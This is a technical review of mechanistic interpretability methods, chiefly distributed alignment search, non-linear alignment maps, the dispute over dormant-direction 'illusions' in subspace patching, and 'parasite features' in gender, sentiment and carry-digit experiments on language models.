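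The ranking depended on the map in networks that had learned the same task without any such guidance. With rotations, And-Or scored higher, particularly in later layers, where And-Or-And fell towards 0.50. With one-layer RevNets, And-Or-And scored higher. Its score was almost perfect even with a hidden size of 4, while And-Or never reached a perfect score at the second layer. With ten-layer RevNets, both algorithms scored almost perfectly everywhere. Sutter and colleagues hypothesise that the network may encode And-Or-And linearly at first and non-linearly later.

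### Language models before and after training

The language-model experiments used the indirect object identification task and four Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Pythia is a family of openly available models with checkpoints saved throughout training. Sutter and colleagues intervened at a middle layer and swapped half of the coordinates, which is generous for the order of the names, a variable with two values. They trained each map for two passes over a million swaps.

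With random weights, all four models reached an IIA of 100 percent under a RevNet. These models cannot do the task and have learned nothing about English or names.

After full training, the 160M and 410M models can do the task, but the 31M and 70M models still can't. RevNets still aligned the algorithm with the two small models, but less well than before training. Sutter and colleagues think this may be because small models saturate late in training. Saturation concentrates their hidden states in a few directions, which would make it harder for the map to extract the information needed for the alignment.

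The 410M model begins to master the task at around training step 3,000. What the alignment score did before that point depended on the map:

- An eight-layer RevNet scored close to 1.00 at every checkpoint, including the untrained one.
- A four-layer RevNet did nearly as well, apart from a noticeable dip at step 1,000. At that stage the model may be predicting words mostly by their overall frequency and ignoring the context, which would leave the map less to work with.
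- RevNets with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later in training.
- A rotation map roughly followed the model's own accuracy and came close to 1.00 only in the fully trained model.

These maps were not always easy to train. For the untrained 31M model, the loss plateaued between steps 4,000 and 6,000 of the map's training, then suddenly dropped. Anyone who stopped the roughly 7,800-step run at step 5,000 would have reported that the algorithm doesn't fit. Among five retrained versions of the 410M model, one never learned the task. Another learned it, but no map fitted, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to poor training of the map. A low score from a flexible map is therefore also hard to interpret, because the map may have been poorly trained.

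### New names

In the main experiment, the training and test data used the same names but had no sentences in common. Sutter and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on the 410M model, training the map on one set of names and testing it on a completely different set.

On new names, the alignment disappeared for the untrained model, even with complex RevNets. For the fully trained model, a RevNet still scored perfectly and a rotation map did reasonably well. In their discussion, Sutter and colleagues describe the result as a failure to generalise without mentioning that it affected only the untrained model. Testing on new names therefore exposed the false finding on the untrained model without undermining the result on the trained one.

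The map had not memorised individual swaps, since even the original test used new sentences. In the equality task, the inputs are random real numbers, so practically every test input was new, and RevNets still scored over 0.80 on an untrained network. Since random weights don't compute whether two objects are equal, the map must have learned to do most of that computation itself.

Something closer to memorisation probably did play a part with names. In an untrained transformer, the weights that turn the word "Juana" into a vector are unrelated to the weights that later turn a vector into the word "Juana". To make the model output the right name, the map has to learn which hidden states produce it, one name at a time. It can't learn this for a name that never appeared in the map's training data. A trained model can already carry a name from its input to its output, so the map only has to get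 the order right.

If this is correct, the new-names test is less informative than it looks. An untrained model would fail it even if the map computed the order of the names perfectly. A trained model could pass it with a map that computes the order itself and relies on the model only for the copying. Passing rules out a dictionary of names, but it doesn't show that the model uses the order variable.

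The network contributes to these scores by supplying information about its input. Random layers preserve this information well, and training can make it harder to recover. That would explain why the small Pythia models scored better before training than after, why the four-layer map dipped at step 1,000, and why the first object was so hard to recover from the trained equality network. On this reading, a RevNet's IIA depends on how easily the map can recover the input from the hidden state and how much computation the map can then do, so it does not show which steps the network goes through.

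### The dilemma

Sutter and colleagues call this problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Linear maps can miss variables that a network encodes non-linearly. But without the restriction to linear maps, there is "no principled way to balance the inherent trade-off" between a map's complexity and its accuracy. A more complex map nearly always scores higher, so the score can't be used to decide how complex the map should be. Researchers had the same argument some years earlier about how powerful a probe could be before it learned the task itself, and according to Sutter and colleagues they never settled it.

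They advise researchers to decide case by case. Linear maps may be a good choice for those with reason to believe that a network encodes the relevant features linearly, although Sutter and colleagues have since weakened this advice in *Parasite Features*. Other researchers have to examine some kind of trade-off between complexity and accuracy.

The Pythia results seem to favour linear maps, because the rotation's score rose with the model's ability while the eight-layer RevNet's score was high from the start. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but write that they "cannot make this intuition formal". The rotation's score would rise with ability if the rotation were detecting the model's own computation, but it would also rise if training merely moved the necessary information into directions that a rotation can reach. The rotation maps also sometimes scored higher than the model did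 on the task, so Sutter and colleagues allow that even these maps may partly "learn the task".

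## Subspace patching that wakes a dormant direction

Before anyone proved the theorem on flexible maps, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) raised a concern about linear ones. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, they argued that DAS can find a direction that controls a network's output even though the network does not rely on it in ordinary runs. Their case needs only a rotation and a single swapped coordinate. They call the swap "patching", the more common name for an interchange intervention.

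### Three neurons that copy a number

Their smallest example is a network that returns its input. It has three hidden neurons, with incoming weights (1, 0, 1) and outgoing weights (0, 2, 1):

$$x \;\mapsto\; \mathbf{h} = (x,\, 0,\, x) \;\mapsto\; 0\cdot x + 2\cdot 0 + 1\cdot x = x$$

The first neuron holds the input, but its outgoing weight is 0. The second neuron has an outgoing weight of 2, but its activation is 0 on every input. Only the third neuron contributes to the output.

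With 1 as the base and 5 as the source, the hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), and a successful swap should change the output from 1 to 5.

| What the swap replaces | New hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Third neuron | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First neuron | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second neuron | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second neurons | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

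For the last row, subtract the base state from the source state, which gives (4, 0, 4). The component of this difference along (1, 1, 0)/√2 is 4/√2. The patch adds that multiple of the direction to the base state, which amounts to adding (2, 2, 0). The result is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. For any base x and source x′, the new state is

$$\Big(\tfrac{x+x'}{2},\ \tfrac{x'-x}{2},\ x\Big)$$

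and the output is x′. So this direction gets an IIA of 1.00, exactly like the third neuron, while the third neuron itself keeps its base value throughout.

This is possible because a rotation uses the same direction to measure a difference and to push the activations. Here the difference comes entirely from the first neuron, while the push has its effect entirely through the second.

A direction is a steering direction if moving the network's state along it changes the output in a predictable way. The second neuron is a dormant direction, which is a steering direction along which the network's states do not vary on the inputs studied. The first neuron is a discriminative direction, because inputs with different values lie at different points along it. It also lies in the null space of the outgoing weights, the set of directions that those weights map to zero. Makelov and colleagues call such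 a direction causally disconnected.

They also worked out which mixture of the two directions has the largest effect. If the patched direction makes an angle α with the disconnected direction, patching shifts the activation along the dormant direction by cos α · sin α times the difference between source and base. That factor is largest at 45 degrees, where it equals one half. In the example, the outgoing weight of 2 cancels the factor of one half.

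### A layer that the task bypasses

The real network was GPT-2 small, and the task was indirect object identification, in which the model must continue a sentence with the name that has appeared only once. Wang and colleagues had already traced how GPT-2 small does this. Each layer of a transformer has attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and an MLP, a small network that processes each position separately. Both add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 add a signal about whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to find and copy the other name.

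The MLP of layer 8 sits between these two groups of heads. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from it, so it was a good place to look for a false finding. Makelov and colleagues ran DAS on its 3,072 hidden neurons and trained a single direction to hold the order of the names. A matrix W converts the neurons' activations into the 768 numbers that go into the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions, three quarters of the total, belong to the null space of W.

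They tested the direction on sentences with a new template and new names, objects and places. Each test pair had the same two names in opposite orders, so a successful patch should make the model prefer the repeated name. They measured the logit difference, the logarithm of the odds of the right name over the repeated one. It averaged about 3.3 without intervention. A drop of 100 percent would eliminate the model's preference, and a larger drop would reverse it.

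To see where an effect comes from, they split a learned direction into two perpendicular parts. One part lies in the null space of W. The other lies in its row space, which contains everything perpendicular to the null space, so only this part can change the layer's output. They patched along each part separately, and they also patched the whole layer. Then they ran the same tests on a direction learned in the residual stream after layer 8:

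| What the patch replaces | Drop in logit difference | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, all hidden neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP, learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP, row-space part only | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP, null-space part only | 0% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream, whole state | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream, learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream, row-space part only | 127.5% | 63.1% |
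| Residual stream, null-space part only | 13.9% | 0.4% |

Replacing the activation of every hidden neuron in the MLP made the model slightly more confident in the right name. If the later heads normally got the order of the names from this layer, the patch should have pushed the model toward the wrong name. Patching only the learned direction did push it that way, but most of the effect disappeared without the direction's null-space part, which has no effect of its own.

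Makelov and colleagues then projected the activations from ordinary runs onto each part of the MLP direction and found that the two name orders were much further apart along the null-space part than along the other part. The two parts have lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal mixture that works best in the toy calculation. The layer's output also fits this account. Measured along the direction that the name-copying heads respond to, the output depends only weakly on the order of the names in ordinary runs, but strongly and with the opposite sign after the patch.

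The later components together respond to every direction in the residual stream, so Makelov and colleagues defined the null space differently there, as the directions that have no effect on the queries of the three main name-copying heads. This is only a proxy, but the contrast with the MLP is large. The learned direction keeps nearly all its effect when its null-space part is removed. It also has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction those heads are most sensitive to, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Of all the model's heads and MLPs, only the heads known to send the signal produced outputs that differed along the learned direction between the two name orders. DAS therefore found a direction that appears to be faithful in the residual stream, but a dubious one in the MLP.

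One could object that a single direction is too narrow for what the MLP represents. Patching 100 dimensions produced a drop of 62 percent. Makelov and colleagues then split each of the 100 basis vectors into its two parts and patched all 200 dimensions. The drop fell to 17 percent, even though the larger subspace contains the smaller one. The toy network shows why. Swapping its first two neurons as separate coordinates gives (5, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1 because the difference in the first neuron can no longer change the second.

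They also trained a direction on an MLP with random weights, scaled so that its output had the usual size. They kept the real MLP in place and added to its output the change that the patch made in the random MLP's output. This lowered the logit difference even more than the original direction had. A random MLP has learned nothing about names, so the effect must depend on where the layer sits in the network.

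Makelov and colleagues therefore expected the same result in any MLP layer between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The matrix W has full rank, so for any direction in the residual stream, some pattern of hidden activations would write to it. The hidden neurons also take their input from the residual stream, so their activations reflect whatever feature it carries. The nonlinearity could destroy that information, but in GPT-2 small it mostly preserved the geometry of the activations in every layer except the first. A dormant direction and a discriminative one in the null space should therefore nearly always be available. They demonstrated the effect on only two tasks, and the claim that it is widespread rests on this argument.

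### Facts and edits

Their other task was factual recall in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. For a pair of facts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "The Colosseum is in Rome", they trained a direction in an MLP layer so that patching along it from the Colosseum prompt into the Eiffel Tower prompt would produce "Rome". They did this separately for 40 pairs covering eight relations. Patching along the learned direction often changed the answer, while patching only its row-space part or the whole MLP layer had almost no effect.

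In a shorter version published under the same title at the ICLR conference, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) add that the difference between the two subjects' activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the null-space part of the learned direction and about 0.4 with the row-space part. So most of the difference that the patch transfers lies in the null space of W, where it does not affect W's output.

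The result bears on model editing. ROME, a method for overwriting a single fact, changes the output matrix of one MLP layer from W to W + **ab**ᵀ, which adds (**b**·**h**)**a** to the layer's output. Patching along a direction **v** adds

$$\big(\mathbf{v}\cdot(\mathbf{h}_{\text{source}}-\mathbf{h}_{\text{base}})\big)\,W\mathbf{v}$$

An edit can reproduce this exactly if **a** equals the vector above and **b** is any vector for which **b**·**h**_base = 1. The edit applies to every token in the text, while the patch applies to only one, but this made a negligible difference to the model's answers.

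A similar conversion works approximately in reverse. Makelov and colleagues closely imitated ROME edits in layers 20 to 35 with a slightly more general intervention on a single direction. When they removed the null-space part of that direction, the intervention achieved less than a thousandth of the possible gain in the new answer's probability.

This could explain a puzzle that Hase and colleagues reported in 2023: ROME can rewrite a fact in layers where the fact does not seem to be stored. An edit is supposed to change the model, so it is fine for it to work through a dormant direction, but its success does not show that the layer held the fact.

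### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (January 2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues accepted most of the measurements but rejected the word "illusion". Their main argument starts from the row-space test. They read Makelov and colleagues as counting a direction as illusory if patching along it works but patching along its row-space part alone works much less well. They apply this standard to the third neuron of the toy network, which everyone agrees the network uses to compute its output.

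The null space of the outgoing weights (0, 2, 1) is a plane. It contains the first neuron's axis, but also (0, −1, 2). The third neuron's direction therefore splits into a null-space part and a row-space part:

$$(0, 0, 1) = (0, -0.4, 0.8) + (0, 0.4, 0.2)$$

With base 1 and source 5, patching with (0, 0.4, 0.2) alone gives an output of 1.8. The output changes by 0.8, compared with 4 for the full neuron, so the working neuron keeps only 20 percent of its effect and fails the test.

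This figure depends on leaving the row-space part at its shortened length. Makelov and colleagues instead patch the line that this part spans, which amounts to first stretching the part to length 1. Stretching raises the output to 5, the full effect, so the neuron passes. Wu and colleagues incorrectly state in a footnote that stretching makes the neuron look even worse.

The correction does not fix the test, though, because the suspect direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 then passes as well. The toy network has only one output, so the row space is a single line, and a swap along that line always transfers the entire output. Without the stretching, the suspect direction keeps 40 percent of its effect, twice as much as the working neuron, so that version of the test does not single it out either.

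The test does work if we treat the third neuron as a separate component. The component made of the first two neurons has outgoing weights (0, 2), and the row-space part of the suspect direction is just the second neuron, so patching it does nothing. This setup is closer to GPT-2, where the MLP corresponds to the first two neurons and the residual stream that runs past it corresponds to the third. But the test's result then depends on where the researcher draws the boundary between components.

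Wu and colleagues next explain why faithful directions overlap with null spaces. As the input varies, a network's hidden states cover only part of the space of possible states. Wu and colleagues call this part the data-induced submanifold, and in the toy network it is the line through (1, 0, 1). It need not be perpendicular to the null space of the later weights, and generally is not, so a direction that follows the natural variation of the states will usually have a null-space part. Wu and colleagues agree that the MLP result will be common, but call it "a simple fact about the geometry of representations".

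That is a good argument against treating any overlap as evidence of error. Under Makelov and colleagues' test, an overlap counts as evidence of error only if most of the effect disappears when the null-space part is removed. Their residual-stream direction, for example, has a null-space part and still passes.

Wu and colleagues also offer a positive account of the suspect direction. If the first two neurons of the toy network are rotated by 45 degrees, the three coordinates of the hidden state become x/√2, −x/√2 and x, with outgoing weights √2, √2 and 1. The output is then

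$$x - x + x$$

In these coordinates, the network holds a second copy of the input along (1, 1, 0)/√2, and another coordinate cancels it. Patching that copy alone gives x′ − x + x = x′. Wu and colleagues conclude that the network has two correct abstractions, one with the input in the third neuron and one with the input in the rotated coordinate. The theory of causal abstraction has no preferred coordinates, so it provides no basis for choosing between them.

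Their remaining objections concern the experiments. The MLP direction flipped only 4.2 percent of predictions, in a model that solves about 91 percent of the task. They routinely see much higher scores with DAS, such as about 85 percent in an earlier study of the language model Alpaca, so they interpret 4.2 percent as a failure to find anything. They also distrust the percentage drop in logit difference as a measure. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference drops by about 50 percent, but the model's behaviour hardly changes.

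With GPT-2's average logit difference of 3.3, the right name is about 27 times as likely as the repeated one, and a drop of 46.7 percent would still leave it about 6 times as likely. Makelov and colleagues had explained that they did not expect many flipped predictions because several heads carry the signal, so a single component can affect the output without determining the answer. The effect is real, but a researcher who relied on IIA would not have reported this direction as a finding.

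Wu and colleagues also object that comparing spreads is only correlational, since activations can track a concept without affecting the output. This is true, but it does little to weaken Makelov and colleagues' argument, because they claim that the null-space part tracks the order of the names without affecting the output. Its lack of effect follows from the definition of a null space.

The objection to the factual recall experiment is stronger. Each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction fits a trivial algorithm that always returns the source's answer, and that many directions could probably do this. Such a direction would be unlikely to work for other facts.

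They also repeated the experiment on names, training on 200 pairs. IIA was about 70 percent in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4 percent in the MLP, close to the original results. IIA rose from about 11 percent at the start of layer 8 to 48 percent at the output of its attention heads and 69 percent at the end of the layer. No single head scored above zero, and the two heads that Wang and colleagues had identified in that layer together scored less than 20 percent, which suggests that the signal is spread across many heads.

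The MLP's activations carry information about the order of the names, since the two orders separate clearly along the null-space part, but W does not pass that part on. The low MLP scores were taken to mean that the activations carry hardly any of this information, which an interchange intervention can't show.

### What is left of the dispute

Makelov and colleagues admit in their original paper that they have no definition of a true mechanistic explanation against which to call another one illusory. They also say that explanations based on whole components need not take precedence over those based on subspaces. As in x − x + x, the MLP might contain two subspaces that both carry the order of the names and cancel each other. Patching the whole layer would then miss them, but patching one of them would reveal it.

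They also show that the toy network's labels depend on the coordinates. In a different rotation, the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 carries the input's whole effect on the output, and the old third neuron becomes a mixture of a disconnected direction and a dormant one. They grant that calling the MLP direction illusory becomes "much more tenuous" if researchers may freely mix activations from different components. But they argue that the boundaries between heads and MLPs are meaningful, because the two have repeatedly been found to do different kinds of work.

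They think cancellation is the less likely explanation of what happens in the MLP, for three reasons. The direction appears even when the layer's weights are random. Strong signals that cancel almost exactly are probably rare. And the cancellation would have to occur in every MLP layer between two communicating components. The first reason is the strongest, because training cannot have put a pair of cancelling signals into a layer that was never trained. Wu and colleagues could still reply that a random layer also has this geometry, and that describing it is not a mistake.

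Further measurements of the layer's output would not settle this, because multiplying by W gives later layers only the sum of the two contributions, and a sum of zero is the same whether two signals cancel or neither is present. Whether to call this an "illusion" therefore depends partly on which units we choose for an explanation. Whether a network "uses" a subspace is also partly a matter of choice. If using a variable means that swapping its value can control the output, the network uses the suspect direction. If it means that the variable makes a difference in ordinary runs, both sides' experiments agree that the MLP layer as a whole makes very little use of the order of the names.

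The experiments leave open whether a direction can depend on a dormant pathway, have a high IIA and also work on new data. Such a direction would mislead a careful user of DAS, but neither experiment produced one. The MLP direction for names worked on new sentences but had a very low IIA. The directions for facts often succeeded, but only on the pairs used to train them.

Geiger, a co-author of the reply, also became a co-author of the conference version. In that version, Makelov and colleagues blame "naïve approaches" to subspace interventions and write that the effect seems strongest when a direction overfits a small dataset. That fits the experiment on facts, but it fits the one on names less well, because the direction there worked on unseen names and templates, and training on only two names did not produce large effects in layers far from the signal. They still advise researchers to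 search in bottlenecks such as the residual stream, where no earlier signal at that position can bypass the patch, and to check more than the final output.

The two sides have not reached agreement since. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, still describe the dormant pathway as a disputed explanation for learned directions whose effects exceed those of whole-state patching. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues agree with Wu and colleagues that relying on a null space is not wrong in itself. They treat the dormant pathway as a special case of a broader problem, in which a map joins two causally unrelated directions, one that separates the inputs and one that steers the output. The steering direction may be either dormant or active in ordinary runs.

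## Joining two unrelated directions into one feature

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues show that a linear map can score highly for a variable the network does not use, even on new data. They introduce the idea with a thought experiment about English grammar.

A competent language model continues "The key next to the counter" with "is" and "The keys next to the counter" with "are", so at some layer its hidden state has a direction that controls whether the verb is singular or plural. We could copy this model and add one neuron to that layer that is −1 if the subject is masculine and 1 if it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing weights, so the copy behaves exactly like the original.

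The model continues both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" with "is", so it does not use a singular verb after a masculine subject and a plural verb after a feminine one. But a rotation map can make it look as though the model does. In a simple example, the hidden state is two numbers, the value of the gender neuron and the position along the number direction, and the model outputs "are" when the second number is positive. The man's sentence might give (−1, −0.5) and the woman's (1, −0.5).

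With the man's sentence as the base and the woman's as the source, we swap along (1, 1)/√2, the direction at 45 degrees to both axes. The two states differ by (2, 0), and the part of this difference along the diagonal is (1, 1). Adding it to the base gives (0, 0.5), so the model outputs "are". With the roles reversed, the result is (0, −1.5) and the model outputs "is". Gender now seems to control the verb, although the gender neuron still has no effect on the output.

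A parasite feature is a variable that an alignment map appears to find by measuring along a discriminative direction and pushing along a steering direction, when the two directions are causally independent in the network. In this example, the gender neuron is the discriminative direction and the number direction is the steering direction. The steering direction isn't dormant, since the model uses it whenever a subject is plural.

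### When a linear map can make the connection

Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can produce a parasite feature under three assumptions. The first two are that a discriminative direction **d** and a steering direction **s** exist. Their third assumption is that **d** and **s** are not parallel and that

$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}}{\varepsilon_{\text{spread}}} > \frac{\varepsilon_{\max}+\delta_{\text{steer}}}{2\,\delta_{\text{disc}}}$$

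| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| δ_disc | Every state lies further than this from zero along **d**, on the side that matches its feature value | 2 |
| ε_spread | Largest difference along **d** between two inputs with the same feature value | 0.5 |
| δ_steer | How far along **s** a state must lie to fix the output | 3 |
| ε_max | Furthest that any ordinary state lies along **s** | 1 |
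| ε_gap | Smallest distance between an ordinary state and a steering threshold | 2 |

With these numbers, the left side is 2/0.5 = 4 and the right side is (1 + 3)/4 = 1, so the condition holds.

The map multiplies the difference along **d** by some factor and pushes the base that far along **s**. If the base and source have different feature values, they are more than 4 apart along **d**. The push must be at least 4, because the base may start at −1 and has to get past 3, so a factor of 1 is enough. If the feature values are the same, the difference is at most 0.5, and the push must stay below 2 to leave the output unchanged, so the factor must be less than 4. Any factor between 1 and 4 works for both kinds of pair. If the difference for pairs with the same value could be as large as 3, the factor would have to be below 2/3, and no factor would work for both.

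To build such a map, recall that a linear map with one swapped coordinate measures along a vector **w** and pushes along a vector **v**, with **w**·**v** = 1. Sutter and colleagues choose

$$\mathbf{w} = \mathbf{d}, \qquad \mathbf{v} = (1-\lambda\rho)\,\mathbf{d} + \lambda\,\mathbf{s}, \qquad \rho = \mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{s}$$

If **d** and **s** are at right angles, ρ is 0 and λ is the factor just described, which can be as large as necessary. If both sentences in the grammar example were at −2 along the number direction instead of −0.5, the swap at 45 degrees would raise the man's sentence by only 1, and no other angle would raise it more. A linear map with λ = 2 would raise it by 4, which would make the verb plural.

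A rotation has to measure and push along the same direction, so it can't amplify anything. For rotations, Sutter and colleagues require δ_disc to be larger than ε_max + δ_steer. They also require the spreads along **d** and **s** to add up to less than twice ε_gap. The numbers in the table fail the first condition, because 2 is less than 4. The two groups of inputs would have to be more than 8 apart instead of 4. (The published proof uses the direction **d** − **s**, which by the paper's own definitions pushes states towards the wrong output. With **d** + **s**, the proof works under the same conditions.)

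The proof for linear maps also assumes that the network's ordinary answers already match the algorithm's, although the theorem does not list this assumption. The theorem on flexible maps needs the same condition. A model that can add meets it for an addition algorithm. But no map can make a model fully match the gender rule, because the model still outputs "is" for the woman's sentence when nothing is swapped. At most, a map can get the swaps between genders right and leave the other swaps without effect, which is what Sutter and colleagues trained for.

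### Gender and verb number in real models

They ran this experiment on Pythia-1B, intervening at the last token of the subject. All the subjects were singular. They trained each map on 400 pairs of sentences and tested it on 50 new pairs, which took about two minutes per layer on one graphics card.

Sutter and colleagues compared a rotation with a "rotation+linear map", which rotates the whole hidden state and then applies an invertible 2×2 matrix to the first two coordinates. The experiment swaps only the first coordinate. Although the paper describes these maps as minimally more expressive than rotations, they can produce any single-coordinate swap that an invertible matrix can. This is because such a swap depends only on **w** and **v**, any two vectors lie in a common plane, and a rotation can move any plane onto the first two coordinates.

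The score for this task is the natural logarithm of how many times more likely the intended verb form became relative to the other. In Pythia-1B, the rotation+linear map had a strong effect across layers and worked best at layer 4. The rotation had some effect, but less consistently.

The results from two other models were more mixed:

| Model | Best rotation | Best rotation+linear map |
|---|---|---|
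| GPT2-medium | 2.53 (about 13 times) | 2.46 (about 12 times) |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 (about 8 times) | 2.83 (about 17 times) |

In GPT2-medium, a plain rotation made a nonsensical rule look fairly good. Sutter and colleagues say that rotations may be finding parasites in this model, or that parasites may emerge with scale, but they don't resolve the question.

The GPT2-medium results also show that training does not always find the best map available. At layer 13 the rotation scored 2.13 and the rotation+linear map only 0.92. Every rotation is also a rotation+linear map whose 2×2 matrix is the identity, so the rotation+linear map could have done at least as well as the rotation on the training pairs. Poor optimisation is the most likely reason for such a large gap. The theorem only guarantees that a suitable map exists, so a low score does not show that a layer is free of parasites.

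Another experiment gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding", followed by a request for the overall sentiment. The adjectives should determine the answer, but Sutter and colleagues trained a map to make entertainment words lead to "positive" and food words to "negative". They trained it on 600 pairs and tested it on 400 others that shared no nouns or adjectives with the training pairs. At layer 22, swapping between the two topics made the intended answer about 37 times more likely relative to the other answer.

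The topic direction and the sentiment direction both generalise, so a map that connects them also works on words outside its training data. Testing on new names had exposed the false finding in an untrained Pythia model, but a test of that kind would not expose this one. The connection was imperfect, since swaps between two nouns of the same topic also shifted the answer, by a score of about 1.5.

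Spurious features like these are more dangerous when the proposed variable is plausible. They do little harm here because nobody would seriously propose that a model computes sentiment from whether a sentence is about food.

### The carry digit

People who add 27 and 64 on paper add 7 and 4, write down 1 and carry 1 into the tens column. Researchers use the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, or *MIB* (2025), to compare methods for finding variables inside language models. One of its tests is whether a model does something similar when it adds. The proposed algorithm has a carry variable that is 1 when the ones digits add up to more than 9 and 0 otherwise. If the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47, replacing the base's carry with the source's should change the answer from 42 to 32.

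In Llama-3.1-8B, DAS with a rotation and 16 swapped coordinates reached an IIA of 65 percent at its best layer and 54 percent on average. Whole-state patching reached 45 percent at best. In Gemma-2, the scores were at chance. The benchmark's developers saw "only faint signs of success", and even these were doubtful because in half the test pairs, the carry flipped while most of the problem stayed fixed, so the tens digit of the answer always changed too. On these pairs, the maps may have picked out the tens digit instead of the carry. The developers report a total failure on randomly chosen pairs.

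They suggested that the models might have no carry variable, or might encode it non-linearly, and wrote that beating these scores would "require genuine progress". A 2025 competition on the benchmark received one new entry for the carry variable, which used a rotation followed by a non-linear squashing function. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) reported in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that it also reached 65 percent. They warned that flexible maps might learn a variable themselves and called for more controls.

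Sutter and colleagues then tried the rotation+linear map on the same model, which solves over 99 percent of these problems. They trained the map on 34,400 pairs, tested it on 1,000 others and intervened at the last token. At layer 20 the map, though still linear, scored at least 96.6 percent, while a rotation with one swapped coordinate did much worse. If the test pairs are comparable, this is more than 30 points above the benchmark's previous best score.

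To check whether this was the progress the benchmark was meant to encourage, Sutter and colleagues changed only what the carry was supposed to do. They looked for maps with which swapping in a carry would change the answer by 1, by 2, and so on up to 9. Every map also scored at least 96.6 percent, even though no method of addition has a carry that adds 3 to the answer. The original finding could still be true, because a real carry variable could exist alongside nine spurious ones. But the score would have been high either way, so it provides almost no evidence that the model carries the one.

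### Mapping the plane

To see what the maps were doing, Sutter and colleagues varied a map's first two coordinates over a grid. For each grid point, they gave a random test prompt those coordinates and recorded how the model's answer changed. They call the resulting picture an intervention landscape.

Prompts with a carry and prompts without one form two separate groups along one diagonal of the plane, while the model's answer changes along the other diagonal. Suppose, in round numbers, that the carry prompts lie at (1, −1) and the others at (−1, 1). Giving a no-carry prompt the first coordinate of a carry prompt moves it to (1, 1) and raises the model's answer by 10. The opposite swap moves a carry prompt to (−1, −1) and lowers the answer by 10. A swap between two prompts of the same kind barely moves either one. The algorithm predicts all of these results.

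Both groups, however, lie in a region where the answer doesn't change. If the experimenters move a carry prompt all the way into the no-carry group, the model still gives its usual answer. If the network took the carry from these coordinates, its answer should have been 10 too low. The swap works only because it changes just one of the two coordinates, which puts the prompt in neither group.

For comparison, Sutter and colleagues trained a rotation+linear map on ordinary subject-verb agreement, which Pythia-1B does follow. The map scored highest at layer 2, with a score of 4.3, or a factor of about 74. There, the singular prompts lay where the model outputs a singular verb and the plural prompts where it outputs a plural one, so moving a prompt from one group to the other changed the verb.

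The position of the prompts seems to be better evidence of a parasite than the right angle between the two directions, which has been treated as the sign of one. A 2×2 matrix can change the angle between two directions, but it can't move a group of prompts from one output region into another. The landscape for gender and verb number adds little, because every subject in that task is singular, so both groups were bound to start in the singular region. The carry landscape is more informative, but it covers only one plane at one layer. If the network stored several copies of the carry, moving a prompt along just one of them might also have no effect.

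### Removing the plane

An ablation tests whether a network needs a subspace by removing it. Sutter and colleagues removed the two dimensions that the carry map had found at layer 20, and Llama's accuracy on addition fell from 99.1 to 98.8 percent. When they removed random two-dimensional subspaces instead, accuracy was 99.12 ± 0.13 percent over ten trials. They conclude that the subspace is enough to control the answer but that addition doesn't depend on it.

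The drop of 0.3 points is tiny, but it is about two and a half times the stated variation between random subspaces, so the plane may matter slightly more than an arbitrary one. A small drop is also weaker evidence of disuse than it seems, because language models can compensate when researchers remove a component. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge this self-repair and call the result strong evidence rather than proof. Ablating the faithful feature for verb number in the same way would be a useful check. If that barely changed the verbs, a small drop would be poor evidence that a network doesn't use a feature.

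The ablation was not possible on the gender task because Pythia doesn't follow the gender rule, so there was no performance for the ablation to reduce.

### When two directions are unrelated

The definition of a parasite requires the two directions to be causally independent, a term Sutter and colleagues leave partly informal. They offer two conditions and think either should generally be enough. The first is that the directions represent concepts that are unrelated in the training data, such as the gender of a subject and the number of a verb. The second is that the directions do not interact inside the network, so that moving along the discriminative direction doesn't affect where the output changes along the steering direction.

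The carry does not meet the first condition, since a carry changes the tens digit. Calling the carry map a parasite therefore depends on the second condition, for which the evidence is the landscape and the ablation. Neither condition is necessary, because a network might process two related concepts separately, or two directions might interact while another part of the network cancels the effect. A defender of the carry map could say that the network connects the two directions in a way that a single plane does not show, but they would need to find that connection in an ordinary run.

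Sutter and colleagues suspect that other methods have the same weakness. A probe for one feature might happen to point along a direction that steers something else. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks hidden states into many features without starting from a proposed algorithm, might merge a discriminative direction and a steering direction into one feature. They have not tested either case.

### Whether the model carries at all

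Even if a map is parasitic, the network could still store the variable elsewhere, or in a form that no linear map can isolate, as Sutter and colleagues point out.

Some evidence suggests that Llama-3.1-8B may not need a carry. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that the model combines the two numbers in the MLP of layer 18. They could swap either number separately just before that MLP, and the sum just after it. The model represents the sum as positions on several circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and 28 neurons perform much of the computation. On the circle with a period of 100, 27 and 64 are 0.27 and 0.64 of a turn, which add up to 0.91 without any carrying.

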